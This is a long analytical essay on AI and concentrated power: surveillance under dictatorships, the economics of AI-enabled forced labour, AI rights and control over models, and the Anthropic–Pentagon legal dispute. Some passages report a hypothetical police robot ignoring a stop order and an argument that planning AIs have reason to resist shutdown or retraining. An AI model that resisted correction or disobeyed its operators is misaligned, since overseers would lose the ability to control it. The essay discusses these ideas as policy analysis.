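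Dictators also make mistakes because their subordinates hide bad news. Weber writes that China's leaders want to see events directly on their screens instead of relying on local officials who exaggerate successes and play down riots. AI could help a good deal with this. However, people who know they are being watched hide what they think, and a model trained to avoid sensitive subjects may be a poor guide to those subjects. Better information also does not guarantee better decisions. In 2022 the government's own covid policy caused the anger, and cameras could only show the results. Weber adds that citizens who know the central government sees everything may start blaming it instead of local officials.

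Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's count, and nuclear weapons make such intervention even less likely. Amodei worries that even if several powers have equally good AI and none can conquer the others, each could repress its own people indefinitely. Competition could still weaken such regimes without an invasion. The Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to deter any attack, but its economy was falling behind the West's, which was part of the reason its leaders began the reforms that helped end the Soviet state. A regime that used AI to keep its economy growing would face less of that pressure.

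AI systems might also disobey. AI agents that act without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's biggest concerns, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Weber suggests that a police robot that learned to pursue people efficiently might ignore an officer who told it to stop, and that a similar fault could spread through a system that runs a whole city. A regime that controlled how its AI was trained could try to remove such faults, along with any refusals that a developer had built in. But methods of making AI do what its operators want are still unreliable, and a dictator who dismissed the army before those methods improved would have nobody to call on if the machines stopped obeying.

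## Coerced labour

A ruler who had replaced soldiers and police with machines might still need people to dig ore, pick crops and put up buildings. AI could make it cheaper to force them to work. Forced labour requires guards to stop people from leaving and overseers to make sure they work, and both are expensive. Guarding one gate around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, any of whom might fall asleep, take a bribe or feel sorry for a prisoner. If cameras, tracking software and eventually armed robots did the same job for much less, employers and governments might force people to work where they now find it easier to pay them.

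Hardly anyone has argued at length that advanced AI could lead to coerced labour. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) summarises a review of 16 articles on the dangers of AGI, and forced labour is not among the review's six categories. Other writers make broader claims that could include it. For example, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that anyone with access to an AGI could try to use it to subjugate the rest of humanity. The case for worrying about forced labour in particular has to draw on research into software that manages employees and on the economics of slavery.

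### Software as overseer

Companies already use software for much of what an overseer does. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, describes programs that schedule shifts, track workers' movements, rate their performance and impose penalties. In warehouses, this surveillance has taken away moments of rest. But these workers can quit, so the software does not have to stop them from leaving.

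People may accept harsh treatment from a program more readily than from a person. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated tasks in the video game Minecraft under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 per cent, but its workers stayed as motivated as the others and thought their treatment was just as fair. The researchers also tested a harsher system that cut wages by 60 per cent on average. They concluded that some systems will feel like coercion and that workers will resist them.

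*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites the economist Bruno Frey's argument that closer monitoring may also reduce effort by destroying people's own motivation to work. Forced labourers have little of that motivation to lose, so the argument is less reassuring about forced labour than about ordinary jobs. An experiment with volunteers in a game also doesn't show how prisoners would behave.

### What makes coercion pay

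*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can both pay a worker and threaten her. The employer chooses an amount of coercion, g, which the paper calls "guns". It stands for anything that makes leaving worse, including armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers. The employer also sets a wage for success and a punishment for failure.

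The worker can refuse and escape, but she then gets only ū − g, where ū is the value of her best alternative, such as a job in a city, and g is the harm the employer does to her before she gets away. If she stays, she chooses her effort, a, which is also the probability that the work succeeds.

Coercion saves the employer money because a worker with a worse alternative will accept lower pay. Each unit of coercion reduces the wage for success by one unit. The employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so the expected saving is a. The employer therefore adds coercion until one more unit would cost as much as it saves:

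η × χ′(g) = a

χ′(g) describes how the cost of an extra unit rises as coercion increases. η (eta) is the general price of coercion, which depends mainly on institutions, regulations and technology. AI would enter the model by lowering η.

Suppose a is 0.8, ū is 20 and χ′(g) is g. If η is 0.1, the employer chooses 8 units of coercion, which leaves the worker with 12. If AI halves η, coercion rises to at least 16, which leaves the worker with 4 or less.

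In the model, cheaper coercion makes workers put in more effort and always leaves them worse off. It also reduces the combined welfare of workers and employers, because employers spend resources on taking value from workers. Employers use more coercion when workers' output is more valuable and less when workers have better alternatives. Coerced workers are therefore worse off with more productive employers, so AI could harm them by making their work more valuable as well as by making them easier to guard.

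These results assume that the employer cannot directly control the worker's effort, which might change if AI monitored her every movement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if employers could dictate effort, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on the worker's alternatives or the price of her output. Each unit of coercion would then save a full unit of expected pay, so the condition would become η × χ′(g) = 1. In the example, coercion would rise from 8 to 10 even if its price stayed the same, and a better job in the city would no longer reduce it.

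Acemoglu and Wolitzky also suggest why coercion is common in exhausting, low-skill work and rare in work that requires care or special skills. Workers avoid learning skills that are useful only to an employer who would respond by coercing them more. AI might weaken this protection. If a program could talk an untrained person through repairing a machine, the employer would need only that person's physical labour.

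Technology is only one part of η, however. Even a factory with perfect cameras cannot hold its workers for long if the police will free them.

### When labour is scarce

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Domar (1969) tried to explain why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting long wars and could not pay its large army from taxes, so it gave its military servants land instead. The land was worth little without peasants to work it, and many peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga. Landowners competing for those who stayed would have had to pay them nearly everything they produced. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, which ended the competition.

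Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can. By this reasoning, employers have the most to gain from forcing people to work when workers are scarce and could otherwise demand high wages.

He admitted that his hypothesis does not explain why serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death made labour very scarce there. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, but also discourages it by improving workers' alternatives. Western European peasants could leave for the towns. Eastern Europe had fewer towns to escape to, while western buyers wanted its crops, and serfdom spread there as the population fell.

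Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, used this framework to study 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. They found that, on balance, landlords used more coercion where labour was scarcer relative to land. All the villages were already under serfdom, so the result is better evidence about what makes serfdom harsher than about what creates it.

### When the danger could be greatest

AI could make forced labour more profitable by cutting the cost of guarding workers. In a hypothetical example, a worker produces output worth 100. A free worker's wage is 70, while a forced worker costs 30 to feed and house and 50 to guard. The employer earns 30 from free labour and 20 from forced labour, and so has no financial reason to use force. If AI cuts the cost of guarding to 10, the employer earns 60 from forced labour, twice as much as from free labour.

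Machines that can do the same work reduce the value of a worker's output, because no customer will pay much more for it than it would cost to have a machine do the work. Once the output is worth less than 40, forced labour loses money even if guarding is cheap.

| Value of output | Cost of guarding | Profit from free labour at a wage of 70 | Profit from forced labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
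| 100 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 50 | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| 35 | 10 | −35 | −5 |

Cheaper control therefore makes forced labour more tempting, while automation makes it less tempting. The danger may peak while AI can direct and watch workers but robots cannot yet replace them. This is an inference from the economics that no study has tested. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay posted online, describes a similar hypothetical period in which AI does the thinking but robots are missing, and people return to the fields and mines to stay useful. They go voluntarily, because it is the best work left.

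The inference also depends on wages. If AI took over office jobs, millions of people might compete for physical work and drive the wage in the example down from 70 to 35. A free worker would then cost less than a forced one, who costs 40 even with cheap guarding. Domar expected slavery to end in much the same way in a poor, crowded society, where slaves "become free provided they stay poor". Cheap AI engineering could instead set off a building boom that made physical workers scarce and expensive. Domar's hypothesis implies that employers would then most want to force people to work.

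The dangerous period could be short if an industrial explosion soon followed. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. If robots did 1 per cent of physical work and their number doubled every year, they could do all of today's physical work within seven years. But growth would probably be slower before the economy was fully automated.

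*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to enslave people, because robots are cheaper, better and more reliable at physical work. This is a good argument about a world full of capable robots, but it does not apply before they exist.

Governments use forced labour to punish opponents and control minorities as well as for profit, so they may continue even if it loses money. Better factory robots would also not necessarily do much to reduce forced prostitution.

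### Forced labour today

In *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Walk Free foundation and the International Organization for Migration estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. Private employers in industries such as farming, construction and domestic work held 17.3 million. Another 6.3 million were in forced commercial sexual exploitation, and states imposed forced labour on 3.9 million. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an older ILO figure of 12.3 million, but the ILO has since changed its methods, so the two figures are not evidence that forced labour has doubled. In 2024 the ILO estimated that private forced labour generated $236 billion a year in illegal profits.

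Employers who use forced labour most often control workers by withholding wages, which the workers would lose if they left. This method affected 36 per cent of people in forced labour, while about one in five faced threats of dismissal. Confinement and physical violence were less common. Most of these employers do not rely on armed guards, so AI guards would save them little, but they would be more useful to those who already confine people.

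Workers from Xinjiang, in western China, live under some of the most intensive surveillance of any labour programme. The Chinese government moves Uyghurs and other minorities into jobs inside and outside the region. It says the jobs are voluntary and reduce poverty. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the region's employment schemes appeared to involve elements of coercion. *Uyghurs for Sale* (2020), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, estimated that the authorities sent more than 80,000 Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China between 2017 and 2019. Many lived in separate dormitories, had government minders and attended political classes after work.

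The institute also described a central database with medical, ideological and employment details for each worker. The database drew partly on a phone app that tracked workers' movements. Human Rights Watch had examined a separate police system in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). That system flagged people as suspicious for behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity, and sent officials to investigate them. Some of those flagged ended up in detention camps.

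Surveillance software helped officials track workers far from home and choose whom to investigate. But tracking a phone does not require AI, and about 100 specialists maintained the workers' database. Officials visited families to recruit workers, while the police and the camps made it dangerous to refuse. The software made an existing system of coercion more thorough, but there is no good evidence that it let the government run the programme with fewer people.

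Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia lure people with false job offers, then hold them in compounds and force them to defraud strangers online. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be in this position. Amnesty International found barbed wire, cameras, armed guards and torture in Cambodian compounds (*I Was Someone Else's Property*, 2025). Cameras help the guards watch people, but the gangs still depend on walls and violence to hold them, and often on corrupt officials to keep the police away.

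In the compounds, AI has mostly helped with the fraud itself. A Kenyan man who escaped from one in Myanmar told Reuters in 2025 that workers there used ChatGPT every day to write convincing messages. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a scam network probably based in Myanmar had also used ChatGPT for office work, such as making schedules and assigning workers' desks and living quarters, which is a small example of AI doing an overseer's job.

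Online fraud, unlike mining or construction, can be automated without robots. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), based partly on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations, found that 87 per cent of the labour consisted of routine conversation that language models could take over. In a week-long test, 46 per cent of participants complied with an AI agent's requests, compared with 18 per cent for human operators. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a tool that makes each captive more productive gives a gang more reason to use coercion. Replacing captives with AI removes that reason, although it leaves the fraud victims no safer. Scam compounds may therefore provide the first real test of whether automation reduces forced labour.

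### When nobody needs the work

People are unlikely to be forced to do work that has no value to others, but they also lose the bargaining power that comes from refusing to do it. In August 1980, striking workers at the Gdańsk shipyard and across Poland forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union. The government had an army, but it needed ships, coal and steel. If machines had produced them, it could have ignored the strike.

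In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that owners of capital and their workers have always depended on each other. Western governments built welfare states partly because they feared that industrial workers would revolt. With capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's production and military strength would no longer depend on its population size. Its elites would have less reason to pay for public education, and no self-interested reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

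Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and thinks AI could also create great abundance. He adds that people who expected to lose to AI whatever they did might put less effort into learning skills, which would make them less productive and easier to replace.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares such a society to a country that lives off oil. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, while one funded by oil can neglect its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to give powerful people everywhere the same freedom.

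The record of oil states only partly supports the comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A country's institutions when the wealth arrives may matter more than where the wealth comes from.

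*The benevolence of the butcher* describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, trade among themselves and leave everyone else to manage alone. Strikes would then achieve nothing, because "you can't withdraw labour no one wants". One reader objected that voters would still control the state, which collects taxes by force and does not depend on the owners' kindness, and that the owners also rely on the law to protect their property. The author replied that such institutions might survive for a while out of habit, but would weaken as powerful people discovered what they could get away with.

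Retired people cannot strike, yet democracies spend enormous sums on their pensions and health care because they vote. But this influence depends on elections, which a government with an obedient automated army could cancel. Losing economic power would therefore be most dangerous for people who had also lost the protection of soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

Human work may also keep some value for longer than Carvalho fears. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that even if AI becomes better at everything, its owners may still profit from leaving some jobs to people. Suppose an AI system can do $1,000 worth of research or $20 worth of paperwork in an hour. While such systems are scarce, its owner gains by using it for research and hiring a person for the paperwork. But if the owner can run another copy for 50 cents an hour, the person will struggle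 to earn more than that for the same work. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people employed without giving them a living wage or enough bargaining power to make a strike effective.

### AI systems as workers

If the machines that replace workers had interests, they might be coerced workers too. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind like a person's. Companies will sell or rent systems like her for their labour. The paper observes that a human in her position would normally have to consent to the work and be paid for it.

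Whether Emma's treatment would be forced labour depends on her moral status, meaning whether she can be wronged for her own sake. A calculator, for example, is not wronged by being made to work all night. The computer scientist Peter Mawhorter argues that anyone who promises a life of ease provided by sentient machines is advocating slavery, perhaps without realising it. He doubts that companies could avoid this problem by building AI without sentience if the systems can reason, make plans and discuss them with one another. Others think a system could do all of this without feeling anything, and no accepted test can settle the matter.

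Salib and Goldstein propose letting AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can, to protect humans. Their case does not depend on whether AIs have moral status. They argue that because present law lets a company shut down or retrain any system whose goals differ from the company's, a system capable of planning has reason to resist before that happens. If the system could earn computing power by trading with people, attacking them would mean losing future income. Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to shut AIs down would work less well, because people could not credibly commit to keeping it.

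*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes letting AI systems own their labour and argues that this would cost little if the systems shared human aims, since they could give the income back. The systems might also gain little, because companies can copy software cheaply and competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them.

Another difficulty with a right to refuse work is that developers train AI systems to be willing. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* considers whether Emma might consent to constant monitoring after being trained to accept it. The paper argues that her consent would not make the monitoring acceptable if it rested on earlier deception and brainwashing. The same objection would apply to an AI that said it was happy to work without pay.

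## Who would control these capabilities

If an AI system follows orders, the danger it poses depends on who can give them. That is often more than one person, because there are four kinds of control over such a system:

1. owning the computers that run it
2. holding the model, which means having a copy of its weights (the numbers a developer sets during training) and being able to run or retrain it
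3. setting the rules for what people may use it for
4. commanding the soldiers, police or machines that act on its output

When the US military used Anthropic's Claude in early 2026, control was divided. Cloud companies ran the computers, Anthropic had trained the model and written the rules of use, and the president commanded the forces. A cloud company could switch off its machines, and Anthropic could refuse to supply a newer model. But in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see what officers typed into the copy they already had, change that copy or shut it down. Anthropic therefore had to trust its customers to obey the contract.

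### The United States and China

Private companies own most of the AI computers in the United States and train the leading models on them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the worldwide total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Google trains its models in its own data centres, while Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google and Amazon. AI companies set the terms of use for their models, but a customer as large as the Pentagon can negotiate different ones. The president commands the armed forces, Congress funds them, and courts can block some actions by either.

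Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also own data centres and models, but the Communist Party can overrule them much more easily. The national intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The army belongs to the party, and Xi Jinping heads both. A company that objected to the army's use of its model could not appeal to an independent court. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Ten days later the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history.

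The Chinese Communist Party has less control over the supply of chips. In 2025 China's best AI chips were behind those of the American company Nvidia. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it could not sell them to China in 2025. The US government and its allies therefore have some influence over how much AI China can run.

### What open-weight models change

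Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the model or control who has it and what they do with it. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used one to build a tool for military intelligence.

Even when a model's weights are public, those with more computers keep an advantage because they can run more copies. If a government has 100,000 servers and an opposition group has ten, the government can run 10,000 times as many copies. It might be able to read every message in the country, while the group could do little more than check its own computers for intruders. Open weights therefore make the most difference to people who need only a few copies, including small businesses, hackers and terrorists.

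Open-weight models also free armies from their suppliers' restrictions. A defence ministry that runs one on its own machines can change it or connect it to a weapon without anyone's permission.

### Amodei's ranking

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a data centre in about 2027. If they follow instructions, a dictator or a company that controlled them might dominate the world. He lists four kinds of actor in order of how much they worry him:

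1. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance state. He thinks China's own people are the most likely victims.
2. Democracies that are strong in AI come next. Amodei wants them to have AI weapons to resist autocracies, but such weapons need so few operators that a government could evade the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army on its own people. He compares these democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.
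3. Other autocracies with large data centres cannot build frontier models themselves. But they could seize data centres that foreign companies had built on their territory and use the models running there.
4. AI companies have computers, models and expertise, and some could try to manipulate many millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal.

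Amodei's most debatable choice is to put companies last. A leading AI company may already have every kind of control except command of armed forces, while an autocracy with a foreign-built data centre has armed forces and computing facilities but lacks the expertise to develop the models. Amodei's order still makes sense if armed forces are the hardest part to acquire, because a company would struggle to raise an army unnoticed, whereas an autocracy can download an open-weight model.

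### Whether the ranking justifies an arms race

If the Chinese Communist Party is the greatest danger, democracies have a reason to build powerful AI first, but critics say this reasoning encourages an arms race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help start one. Fearon's and Powell's work on bargaining implies that such a race could also give China's leaders a motive for a preventive attack or sabotage.

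Amodei accepts that building AI carefully conflicts with staying ahead of autocracies. He thinks a complete stop is unrealistic, because autocracies would continue if companies in democracies stopped. He would deny autocracies advanced chips for several years and use that time to develop AI more carefully. He would also use laws to limit the race between companies in democracies.

This plan might make AI safer, but it does little to reassure China, whose leaders would see a rival trying to hold them back. It also relies on democracies to use their lead to be cautious. A company with a two-year lead could spend an extra year on safety tests, but it could also spend that year extending its lead, which investors and generals might prefer.

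Other critics say Amodei's warnings serve his company. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, accused him of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. That October David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the company over its competitors. Anthropic's interests give both charges some basis, since chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals and large companies can afford to comply with safety rules more easily than small ones. Huang has an interest too, because Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China.

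Amodei called Huang's claim an outrageous lie and said he wanted companies to compete to be the safest. He answered Sacks by pointing out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He has also said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic has therefore sometimes held positions that cost it money, though this refusal may also have slowed its competitors.

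### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Within weeks of publishing the essay, Amodei was in open conflict with the U.S. government over AI weapons and surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

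In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which concerned autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been, and AI could combine these with other data to describe almost anyone's private life.

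Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, gave a practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He argued that the exception would be useless if the call took ten minutes and an incoming missile took five.

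Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another Pentagon supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners. That label would mark Anthropic as a danger to national security, yet he also suggested that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

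Anthropic refused. On 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

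### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each use in a different court. One, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, section 4713 of title 41, covers similar acts by "any person".

Lin considered the label under section 3252, as well as Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. She temporarily blocked all three in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

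The government's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it could do neither, the government argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update. This is a more serious concern, because nobody can fully inspect a large model. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, and claimed that the difference was that it trusted Anthropic less.

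Lin found other reasons to doubt that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the Pentagon completed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Government agencies were also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

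The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on section 4713 on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He reasoned that this, together with the argument over the overseas operation, gave the Pentagon enough reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

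Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, taking the view that a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose a supply chain risk in the legal sense, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her distinction is important because a buyer can test for an announced restriction and choose another product, whereas a saboteur hides what the product will do.

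Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders. The appeals court's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's decision lets other federal agencies use Claude and lets contractors use it in their other work. MeriTalk reported that the courts' temporary orders that spring had divided the matter the same way.

The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing criticism, while the appeals court saw it as a customer insisting on a contract term. The appeals court argued convincingly that the Pentagon needs dependable tools, but the Pentagon could have met that need by buying another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Lin's explanation fits the public threats and Michael's email better. Neither court decided whether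 the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling although Congress had described different threats when it passed the law. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

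### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The extracts OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to the existing rules, since the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

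OpenAI later added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safeguards instead of handing over copies. If those safeguards work, they give OpenAI a technical means of enforcing its limits, which Anthropic did not have. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, Axios reported in February.

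### Government control over releases

In 2026 the US government also gained influence over which models companies could release. In June Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require companies to get a licence.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A company with customers worldwide may find it easier to withdraw a model completely than to work out which users it can still serve. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

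OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) analyzes these measures as a licensing system in practice. A company has good reason to accept a voluntary review if it thinks the government will otherwise use a compulsory power. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily judge how fairly officials treat different companies.

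Thirty days of early access could make the public safer if officials used the time to find dangerous flaws and protect hospitals and power stations. It would also give the government's own hackers a month with a model that nobody else had, and release controls on companies and their customers do not restrain the government that runs them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for stronger controls with clearer limits. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed, but the law would protect companies from political favouritism. Without that protection, an administration with a broad power to block releases could have used it against Anthropic during the Pentagon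 dispute. Domestic repression is not among the four risks, so a model designed to help a government watch its citizens could pass every test. Amodei proposes separate laws to address this.

### Whom each remedy restrains

Most proposals for controlling dangerous uses of AI restrain one group by giving more power to another.

| Remedy | Whom it restrains | Whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | China and other countries that cannot make enough advanced chips | Countries and companies that already have the chips |
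| A lead for democracies | Autocracies | The leading democracy's government and AI companies |
| Spreading access | Anyone seeking a monopoly | Smaller countries and companies, but also terrorists and dictators |
| Legislative and judicial checks | Presidents, ministers and armed forces | Legislators and judges |
| Company limits on use | Customers, including governments | Company executives |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Officials and commanders | Whoever trains the model |
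| International agreement | Governments that sign and comply | Governments that cheat or refuse to sign |

Chip controls can delay a rival but are unlikely to stop it permanently. If a country had one-fifth as much computing power as the leader, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for an ability by two-thirds each year, the country would reach that ability about a year and a half after the leader. The delay could be longer if the controls also made chips harder to replace, or shorter if they pushed the country to build a better chip industry. Amodei compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. In December 2025, however, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government receiving 25 per cent of the revenue.

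A democracy's lead in advanced AI is safest when voters, courts and legislators can still control its government. Otherwise, its citizens would have no more protection from their own rulers than foreigners would. Amodei therefore supports both chip controls and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and accepts military uses that would not make democracies more like the autocracies they oppose.

If ten countries have similar AI, it is harder for any of them to dominate the rest, but any of the ten governments might use it recklessly, and there are ten sets of weights to steal. Wide access suits a defensive tool, such as one that finds software flaws before release, much better than a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may do both.

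Courts and legislatures can restrain a government at home, but often slowly. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic after 27 days and took six months to reach a final ruling. That is quick for a lawsuit, but a coup can happen much faster. Judges also hesitate to interfere in a war. When the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed Anthropic's financial losses against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Much military and intelligence work is also secret, and people can't sue over abuses they don't know about.

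Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to be accountable to courts, legislation and senior commanders. This would mean that if a president ordered a drone army to close parliament and a court blocked the order, the drones would have to comply with the court. Engineers would need to build that in beforehand, perhaps by requiring codes from more than one branch of government. They would also have to stop an enemy from disabling the drones with a forged order.

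Limits set by companies work faster than courts, but they last only while the customer cannot find another supplier. If five capable suppliers each have an even chance of accepting a demand, the chance that at least one accepts is about 97 per cent. Limits on the two uses that Anthropic refused would therefore be much stronger if the law applied them to every supplier. Such a law would also answer Hegseth's objection that unelected executives should not decide how the military fights, because elected legislators would decide instead.

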